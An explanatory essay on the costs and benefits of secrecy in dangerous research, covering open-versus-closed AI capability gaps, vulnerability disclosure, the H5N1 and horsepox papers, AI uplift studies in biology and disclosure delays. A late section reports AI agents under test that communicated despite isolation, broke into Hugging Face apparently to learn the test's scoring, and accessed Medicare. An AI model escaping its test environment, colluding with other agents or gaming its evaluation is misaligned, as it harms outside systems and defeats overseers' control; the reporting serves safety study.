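With these numbers, perfect protection against spies extends the company's lead by only one month if customers can still distill the model by copying its answers, but by six months if the company has already stopped distillation. A developer can stop distillation completely by keeping a model for internal use, but then it cannot sell access to that model. No security measure can extend the lead beyond the time a rival needs to make the discovery independently.

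### Measuring the gap

Researchers can estimate how quickly AI capabilities spread by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The gap grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score.

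The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch AI points out that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that open models trail the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. It was further behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about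 20 hours, and got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

Withholding an AI model that is very good at hacking still gives defenders about half a year to find and fix weaknesses, provided that they have access to the model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued prematurely that withholding such models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had become pointless. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a similar result for the next leading Chinese model. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months.

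These figures measure how soon people outside the leading companies can do something, but not how they learned to do it. A four-month gap could mean that a rival stole the method on the first day and needed four months to train a model, or that nothing leaked and the rival discovered the method alone. A rival might also know every secret and still trail by a year because it has too few chips.

The gap between the release of a company's model and the release of an open model that matches it can also understate how long a method stayed secret, because it leaves out the time before the first release. If a company finds a method in January and releases a model in June, and an open model matches it in October, the measured gap is four months, but the method may have stayed secret for nine. A government can use the measured gap directly to decide when hospitals must improve their defences. To judge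 whether better security would lengthen the gap, officials need evidence about how open models catch up, which companies seldom publish.

### Years, months or nothing

Secrecy lasts longest when few people could make the discovery and its owner can use it without showing it to anyone.

| What secrecy gains | When this happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Few groups are working on the problem, and using the discovery does not reveal it | British government mathematicians worked out a practical form of public-key encryption in 1973, and academics published the same method in 1977 |
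| Years | Rivals also need scarce materials, factories or practical skills | The Soviet Union needed four years to copy the plutonium bomb, even with a detailed description |
| Months | Several capable rivals know that something is possible and can study the product | OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 |
| Little or nothing | Another group is about to publish, or people can infer the secret from something public | The release of neutrons in fission, which two groups found in the same month |

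The British government kept its encryption work classified until 1997, though anyone could have read about the method in a journal for the previous 20 years. The length of time a document stays classified is therefore a poor measure of how long the secrecy protected anything.

AI is making some secrets easier to infer. When the makers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the corrected code may be visible before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned such fixes in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Project Zero allows users 30 days to install a fix, but that period offers less protection if an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix.

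Secrecy that depends on the cost of reproducing a result also weakens with time, even if nobody leaks anything. If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a result that costs $100 million to reproduce today will cost about $1.2 million in four years. A developer that relies on training costs to keep a dangerous capability out of reach therefore has only a few years before much smaller groups can afford it. Plutonium has not become cheaper nearly as fast, which is why a bomb design from the 1940s is still of little use to someone without a reactor.

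## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Withholding a result for six months does some good if attackers would have gained more from it in that time than defenders, and does harm if defenders would have. Programmers and virologists often disagree about which case is more common, partly because a programmer may fix a software flaw in an afternoon, while a vaccine can take years to develop.

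### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to explain why the answer varies. They wrote after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, when other AI researchers were defending immediate publication with arguments from software security. A University of Washington team, for example, had built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and argued that releasing it would help people learn to detect such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the arguments from software security would hold for AI.

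Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents anyway or learned them from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't understand the paper, or if they would still need money, equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a publication help different people. A new idea is most useful to experts, code helps people who could not have written it, and a model's weights help those who could not afford to train one.

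Like attackers, defenders may already know the result or be unable to use it. But defenders also need someone to find a defence, which may not exist, and that defence then has to reach everyone at risk. A company can fix its own website immediately, while door locks have to be changed one building at a time.

Scientists often defend a risky paper by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest they ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a field that can coordinate, because otherwise every group can use the same excuse. It is less helpful to a group whose rivals have already refused to delay publication, which was Szilard's situation in 1939.

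Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research with a potential for misuse would, in a significant share of cases, help misuse more than prevent it. Many attacks with AI exploit ordinary human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no software update can change. Criminals had already stolen money by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. When the team behind Grover, a model that generates and detects fake news, used its detector to filter out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

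Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse in most of their paper, and left out the other benefits of science. A paper that slightly helps attackers may still be worth publishing if it also helps cure a disease.

### How much defences must improve

Suppose a kind of attack has a 0.10% chance of happening each year and would do a million units of harm. The expected harm is then 1,000 units a year. If publishing a method raises the chance to 0.15% and defences stay the same, the expected harm rises to 1,500 units a year.

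Publication reduces the expected harm only if it also leads to defences that cut the damage from each attack by more than a third. If they cut it by exactly a third, the expected harm is 0.15% of about 667,000, or 1,000 units, the same as without publication. More generally, if publication multiplies the chance of an attack by k, defences must reduce the damage by more than 1 − 1/k, which is half if the chance doubles and 90% if it rises tenfold.

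Timing also matters, because even if a new defence would halve the damage from an attack, attackers can use a paper before that defence is ready.

| What happens | Expected harm over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Nobody publishes, and the method stays secret | 20,000 |
| The discoverers publish, and the defence is ready after five years | 18,750 |
| The discoverers publish, and the defence is ready after eight years | 21,000 |
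| The discoverers keep quiet, another group publishes five years later, and the defence takes eight more years | 22,250 |
| The discoverers tell only the defenders, nothing leaks, and the defence is ready after eight years | 14,000 |

If a defence takes eight years to develop, publishing a discovery is worse than keeping it secret permanently but better than keeping it secret for only five years, because that delay makes defenders start five years later. Telling only the defenders is by far the best option in this case, if the discoverers can find them and they don't leak it.

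Nobody knows the real probabilities for a pandemic virus. The calculation is useful mainly because it forces people who favour publication to say which defence they expect, how much it will help and when it will be ready.

### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

Publication is most likely to help defenders in software. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many machines install it automatically. They also thought that attackers could easily find flaws on their own.

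Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that exploited software flaws before anyone had disclosed them. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), they identified 18 such flaws. Attackers had exploited them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, usually against few victims. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

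Many of the later attacks hit machines that already had the patch, so this is a weaker argument for secrecy than it looks. By the formula above, if attacks become 1,000 times as common, disclosure reduces the number that succeed only if more than 99.9% of them fail. The sample also included only flaws that attackers already knew about, which are the ones defenders most need to hear about.

Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) used decoy computers to count attacks and found that releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, which then gradually declined. Attackers seem to learn from the patch itself, so a company that releases one to help its customers also gives attackers some help. Arora, Telang and two colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

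Attackers may independently find software flaws less often than advocates of openness assume. RAND researchers studied more than 200 secret flaws and their exploits, and estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a typical collection within a year. If so, someone who finds an unknown flaw usually has time to tell the software's maker privately. AI systems that search for flaws will probably shorten that time.

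The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what happens when a patch spreads slowly. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack code stolen from the National Security Agency, and in May somebody used it in a program that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after the patch came out. Publication therefore helps defenders most when a patch is ready and users install it quickly. Publishing working attack code before users have installed a patch can do a lot of harm, even in software.

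### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made an H5N1 virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. Virologists study flu in ferrets because the animals catch and spread it much as people do. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people.

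Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Lewis and colleagues note that each of the mutations in Fouchier's virus had appeared in natural strains, but never all in the same strain. This suggested that they might eventually combine in nature, which made the research both more alarming and more useful.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government but had no power over the journals. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously against full publication. They wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, because they thought the danger of misuse outweighed the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and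 bioethics*). Approved researchers would still have received those details under the plan (*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*).

Fouchier wanted health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks to have the full list of mutations, so they could recognise a dangerous strain and stamp it out quickly. He also thought terrorists had much easier options than modifying a flu virus, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. In January 2012, 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for discussion, but the pause lasted a year.

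The case for leaving out the details soon weakened. In February, experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from the first reports. American officials also found that export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to share the details only with selected scientists.

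The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority no longer thought that the papers would give an attacker immediate help, and new evidence had persuaded them that the results could improve the monitoring of birds. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged a one-sided meeting. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he got the export licence that the Dutch government required.

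The defensive benefit was modest. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled a list of mutations for laboratories to look for, and scientists checked for similar changes when H5N1 spread through American dairy herds in 2024. But a mutation that is dangerous in one strain can be harmless in another, so finding it in a bird is not a reliable warning. In 2012, few countries with outbreaks could sequence many viruses quickly, and neither paper led directly to a new vaccine.

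As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the papers in an attack, but this is almost no evidence that publishing them was safe. With the probabilities in the earlier example, the chance of 14 years without an attack is 98.6% if the method stays secret and 97.9% if it is published, so people on both sides of the debate should have expected no attack.

The board's change of mind was defensible, because the conference and the press had already revealed that such a virus was possible, and few people had the skill to use the details. The decision to do the experiments mattered more, and the board had no part in it. From October 2014 to December 2017, the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) complained that there was still no agreement on how to oversee dual-use research.

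### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans described in *PLOS ONE* how it had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that scientists believed was extinct in nature. The team had ordered the DNA from a commercial supplier. Horsepox does not endanger people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, whose genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s. The American company Tonix paid for the work because it hoped to make a safer smallpox vaccine.

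| | H5N1 papers | Horsepox paper |
|---|---|---|
| What defenders learned | Natural strains might be closer to spreading between people than many experts had thought | Scientists could rebuild a virus of this kind from its sequence, as many experts already believed |
| Existing protection | Little immunity to H5N1 in the population | Large stockpiles of smallpox vaccine, including a safer type already licensed in Europe |
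| Who might misuse the details | Skilled virologists | Skilled virologists who wanted smallpox but could not get a sample |
| Main use of the details | Monitoring birds and understanding how flu adapts | Making one new vaccine |

*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected David Evans's paper on synthesizing horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, before *PLOS ONE* published it. A *PLOS ONE* committee had concluded that the paper's benefits outweighed its risks. Evans argued that the danger had existed since other scientists built a poliovirus from published data in 2002, and that governments needed to accept this. That was a good reason to warn governments, but he had already told WHO's smallpox advisers about the work in 2016. Publishing the methods added little to that warning and may have helped a less experienced team avoid some mistakes.

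The horsepox paper was harder to defend than the H5N1 papers, because nobody needed to watch for horsepox in the wild and a company can develop a vaccine without teaching others to make the virus it is based on. Seven years later, Tonix still had no approved horsepox vaccine.

### Whether AI lets novices use what scientists publish

An AI system that can explain a paper and correct a beginner's mistakes might weaken the usual reassurance that only experts could use papers like these. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much AI helps novices in biology, and their results seem to conflict.

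Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the larger study, a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

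Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though chance could explain the difference. They also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.6.

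So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 AI, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Some were multiple-choice and others involved programming, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

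On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it scored 5%, and experts using only the internet scored 22%. The experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

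Both studies used models of similar age, so the models probably don't explain the difference. A computer test ends when the participant submits an answer, but in a laboratory the participant also has to carry it out, which takes tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't easily convey in words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. The models also recommended wrong materials for one of the hardest tasks, and a novice was unlikely to notice.

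AI could even have given the same help in both studies without the laboratory trial detecting it. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of working out what to do, from 30% to 60%, but only 15% of those who know what to do have the manual skill to finish. The overall success rate then rises from 4.5% to 9%. In groups of about 77, that means three or four people succeed without AI and seven succeed with it, a difference that often arises by chance.

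Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology problem. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, which is no clear difference. The paper may already have supplied what the AI would have told them, in which case AI matters most when a novice would not find or understand the right publication. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

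Neither study shows what novices could do with a model from late 2026. The newest model in the laboratory trial came out in August 2025, and the main models in the computer study came out earlier that year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A better model might make fewer mistakes about materials, or watch through a camera and correct a novice's technique. Only another laboratory trial can show how much that would help.

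Skilled actors may be a greater worry than novices, although national security experts in one survey were most concerned about less skilled actors. Of the more than 100 respondents, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon, or will do so within two or three years. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also reports five cases in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of serious state-linked research, not of an imminent attack. People like these can already use a technical paper, so publication may help them even if novices still cannot follow it.

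### Viruses designed with AI

Experts can also use AI to make things that don't exist in nature. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete virus genomes designed this way. The viruses infect only bacteria. The team, based mainly at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to generate thousands of candidate genomes, with a well-studied natural virus as a template, and then filtered them by computer. They built 285 of the candidates, of which 16 worked, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

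The benefit to medicine could be large. Doctors sometimes treat infections with viruses that kill bacteria, but the bacteria can evolve resistance. A mixture of the designed viruses quickly overcame bacteria that resisted the natural virus used as the design template, while a similar mixture of natural viruses could not.

The new viruses do not threaten people, but an attacker could retrain a model on the viruses its developers left out, including those that infect people, and apply the method to them. The attacker would also have to build and test hundreds of genomes, which requires a well-equipped laboratory and considerable skill. From the published results, they would know that about one design in 18 worked when the target was a small, very well-understood virus. Larger viruses that infect people would probably be much harder to design, but nobody knows how much harder. Allison Berke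 of RAND told Scientific American that it was unclear whether a model would need data on flu viruses to recreate the 1918 pandemic strain, or could infer it from other viruses (Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*).

In a commentary published alongside the paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called for laws requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, Xinhua reports. Such laws would help, but screening software may miss a newly designed virus, as it missed Microsoft's redesigned toxins.

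By August 2026, the journal could no longer prevent the method from spreading, because the team had posted its draft online in September 2025 and anyone could already download the model. Publishing the paper still seems right. The medical benefit is direct, the viruses are harmless to people, and the demonstration should persuade governments to require screening. The argument for publishing a similar paper about viruses that infect mammals would be much weaker.

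### How much depends on the field

The answer depends mainly on whether defenders can use the knowledge. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He followed the customs of his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider what would have happened if scientists had published methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s. The methods could have helped India and Pakistan build bombs but would not have helped anyone build better shelters.

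| Knowledge | What defenders can do with it | How quickly the defence can spread | Whom publication probably helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that has a patch | Install the patch | Hours to months | Defenders |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Replace the locks | Years | Attackers |
| A way to imitate voices with AI | Confirm unusual requests by another route | As fast as people change their habits | Attackers at first |
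| The sequence of a virus already causing an outbreak | Develop tests and vaccines | Weeks for tests, months or years for vaccines | Defenders |
| A way to make a virus more dangerous | Watch for similar natural strains and try to prepare treatments | Years, if a treatment is possible | Attackers, unless nature is about to do the same |
| A way to enrich uranium | Almost nothing | Never | Attackers |

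The two virus rows differ more from each other than biology as a whole differs from software, so a single rule for all biological research would be wrong much of the time. The table also reflects today's attackers and defences. If AI guides amateurs through laboratory work, many more people will be able to use the H5N1 and horsepox papers than could when the journals published them. Faster vaccine development would also help defenders. An editor deciding whether to publish a dangerous method should therefore consider who might be able to use it in ten years, since the paper will still be available then.

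## What secrecy costs science and safety

An editor who withholds a dangerous method also keeps it from people who would have used it well, and the work they would have done with it is hard to measure. Economists have measured similar losses in less dangerous fields by studying natural experiments, in which an event changed some researchers' access to knowledge but not that of similar researchers. They compare what the two groups did next.

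### What follow-up research loses

The First World War split science into two camps. Foreign journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to cite it.

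Iaria and his co-authors then compared scientists who had depended on the best research from the other camp with those who had depended on the best from home. Their estimates imply that American biochemists, who had relied on foreign work, published about 30% fewer papers a year after 1914 relative to American biologists, who had not. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those relying on the top 3% or 5%. Productive scientists lost far more than unproductive ones.

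War disrupts science in other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole field within one camp, and when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that scientists cut off from foreign research had died more often. The result is hard to apply to secrecy mainly because these scientists lost touch with much of a foreign literature, while an editor who cuts the methods from one paper withholds very little.

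Much milder restrictions also reduce research. From 2001 to 2003, the company Celera controlled data on about 1,700 human genes that the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use them freely for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on them. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%.

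By 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. This gap suggests an even larger loss, but Celera's genes were less promising on average because the public project had deliberately started with some genes already linked to diseases. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released some of them in 2002 and the rest in 2003, and she found no sign that it had released the more promising ones first. Scientists' knowledge of the second group seems to have stayed about a year behind. Her estimates leave out any benefit from competition with Celera, which may have made the public project work faster.

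Removing a restriction had a similar effect in mouse genetics. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice, and it demanded costly licences and rights over later discoveries, even from academics. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with NIH to let academics use the mice on simple terms. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later work on these mice with work on mice that the agreements did not cover. Openness brought in new researchers and led to more varied research, and it did not reduce the number of new engineered mice that scientists created.

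An earlier draft, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008), put the rise in citations at 24%. In a later lecture, *Économie de la science* (2016), Philippe Aghion estimated it at 30%. After allowing for existing trends, he found an immediate rise of about 15%, which then grew by about 5% a year. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 14%, which could have been chance. The agreements covered 130 of the 2,171 papers in this version of the study, so the exact figures are uncertain.

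Unlike Celera and DuPont, the American patent office was trying to keep discoveries from the public. During the Second World War it issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. Applicants could not get a patent while an order lasted, and they risked up to two years in prison if they disobeyed it. In November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares long periods of secrecy with short ones. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross measured each against ordinary patents of the same type and year. Among applicants without government research contracts, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years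 after the original and then faded, so inventors seem to have missed several years of follow-up work but not lost the ideas permanently.

Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. This effect was strongest among small firms and lasted until at least 1960. DuPont's product catalogues from 1944 and 1946 contain almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from other patents.

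Secrecy orders took away both patent rights and publicity, so Gross could not separate the effects of losing each. Some firms may also have kept inventing without applying for patents. He left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after 1945, so his estimates do not cover the most dangerous research of the war. The policy did achieve its purpose. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended.

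### Why dangerous research may differ

Secrecy about pathogens or AI may reduce follow-up research by more or less than a quarter, and a reduction of that size may not be equally bad there. When a study measures the effect by counting papers, every missing paper counts as a loss. In a dangerous field, some of those papers would have helped attackers, and preventing them is the reason for secrecy.

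Suppose withholding a method prevents 25 of 100 follow-up projects. If each project would do one unit of good, secrecy loses 25 units of benefit. But if five of the 100 would each do 20 units of harm instead, secrecy on average loses about 24 units of benefit and prevents 25 units of harm, so the two roughly cancel out.

Counting papers can also understate the loss, because every missing paper counts the same. Suppose one of the 100 projects would reveal a fault that would otherwise cause an accident doing 1,000 units of harm. A one-in-four chance of losing that project means an average loss of 250 units, ten times all the ordinary losses combined.

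Dangerous fields also tend to be small, so losing a few newcomers to secrecy can do more harm. Five people could be a large share of those working on an obscure pathogen, whereas cancer research has thousands of scientists. But researchers who avoid a restricted subject usually work on something else, so science as a whole loses less than the subject does. The four natural experiments are good evidence that restrictions reduce follow-up work, but they cannot show whether a particular secret is worth keeping.

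### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

Secrecy can also hide an accident from people who need to know about it. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. It kept to this story for more than a decade because the truth would have exposed work on biological weapons, which it had promised by treaty not to develop.

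The false explanation was fairly successful. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to argue that bad meat was the cause. American intelligence agencies had suspected the laboratory since 1980 but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who investigated the outbreak, found the Soviet account plausible for much of that time.

Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson's team was able to visit the city. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

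Some victims fell ill about six weeks after the release. Doctors in other countries could have used this fact, since it affects how long someone who has inhaled spores should take antibiotics. Meselson and his colleagues published this finding in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. Nobody has confirmed this from documents, but it is the kind of mistake that other laboratories could learn from. Suppose 20 laboratories share a weakness that gives each a 5% chance of a leak every year. They should expect about one leak a year if they all keep quiet and change nothing, but only one in total if the first laboratory to have a leak warns the others and they all fix the weakness.

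### The coronavirus genome

In January 2020, a much shorter delay affected many more people. Several Chinese laboratories had the genome of the new coronavirus before anyone published it, and scientists abroad needed it to design tests and vaccines.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou, has most of the genome from a patient in Wuhan |
| 28 December | Lili Ren, of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, submits a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a database run by NIH |
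| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has the full genome |
| 3 January | China's National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish information about the virus without permission |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's group in Shanghai also has the genome, submits it to GenBank and alerts the health authorities |
| 9 January | China announces that a new coronavirus is causing the outbreak |
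| 11 January | Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, posts Zhang's sequence online with his permission |
| 12 January | China shares official sequences, and the authorities order Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" |

The genome became public nine days after a government laboratory had the full sequence, and two weeks after Ren's submission. While WHO publicly praised China's openness, its officials complained in private that China was giving them too little information, according to recordings the Associated Press later obtained.

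The order of 3 January shows that officials restricted publication, but it doesn't explain the whole delay. Ren had submitted her sequence to GenBank six days earlier. GenBank's staff asked her for missing technical details, received no reply and eventually deleted the submission. The American government didn't disclose this until January 2024. The public record doesn't show why Ren didn't reply, or when China's top leaders learned that laboratories had the genome.

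The delay in publishing the virus's genome slowed testing. Doctors in Thailand had a patient who arrived from Wuhan on 8 January, and Thai scientists had sequenced part of the virus, but they needed the published genome for comparison before they could identify it with confidence. On 13 January, Thailand announced the first known case outside China.

The effect on vaccines is less clear. Moderna could have settled its design about nine days earlier, but that might not have produced trial results nine days sooner. The final trials could not finish until enough volunteers had caught the disease, and infections were less common nine days earlier. Chinese officials also did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and that delay may have done more harm.

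### Two disclosures by OpenAI

Companies can also hide failures or be slow to report them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and so did METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the risks of advanced AI. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Other developers can use these findings to check whether agents in their own tests can communicate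 with one another or escape the test environment.

The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days, possibly nearly six weeks, after learning of it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and told the public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. In the Medicare case, the government had to wait for OpenAI to discover the access and report it. A company may reasonably need time to establish the facts, but a government can start checking its systems as soon as it hears of a possible problem. A legal deadline would give the company less discretion over when to report.

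The date of a report lets outsiders judge how quickly a company admitted a failure. To prevent a similar one, they also need to know how the AI system behaved, which is why METR's findings were useful. But METR described its investigation as brief, and outside investigators can study only the records a company has kept and is willing to share.

### What biosecurity researchers say

Secrecy can also hinder people whose job is to prevent a catastrophe. In *Anonymous answers*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 11 biosecurity experts describe how they handle dangerous information.

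One expert found it surprisingly difficult even to define the problem when entering the field, because colleagues would not describe it. This expert thought that secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. It also makes outsiders doubt that catastrophic biological risks are serious. Scientists resent restrictions when nobody will tell them the reason, and some respond with ridicule.

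Another expert had more trouble with information that other people withheld than with handling sensitive information personally. Withheld information causes more trouble for junior staff, because they find it hard to judge which work matters most. According to this expert, a few people in the field have gained a lot of influence by knowing things that others do not. On subjects where the expert could check their reasoning, these influential people made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust.

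In a third complaint, the expert said that the government gives the people who screen DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, so a customer might order one of the others without the screeners recognising it. The expert thought the government treats the people responsible for stopping dangerous orders as "untrusted third parties".

Anonymous complaints are hard to check, and 80,000 Hours did not choose its experts at random. The complaint about DNA orders is the most convincing because it specifies who needs information and what they need to know. The government could give them that information without publishing it.

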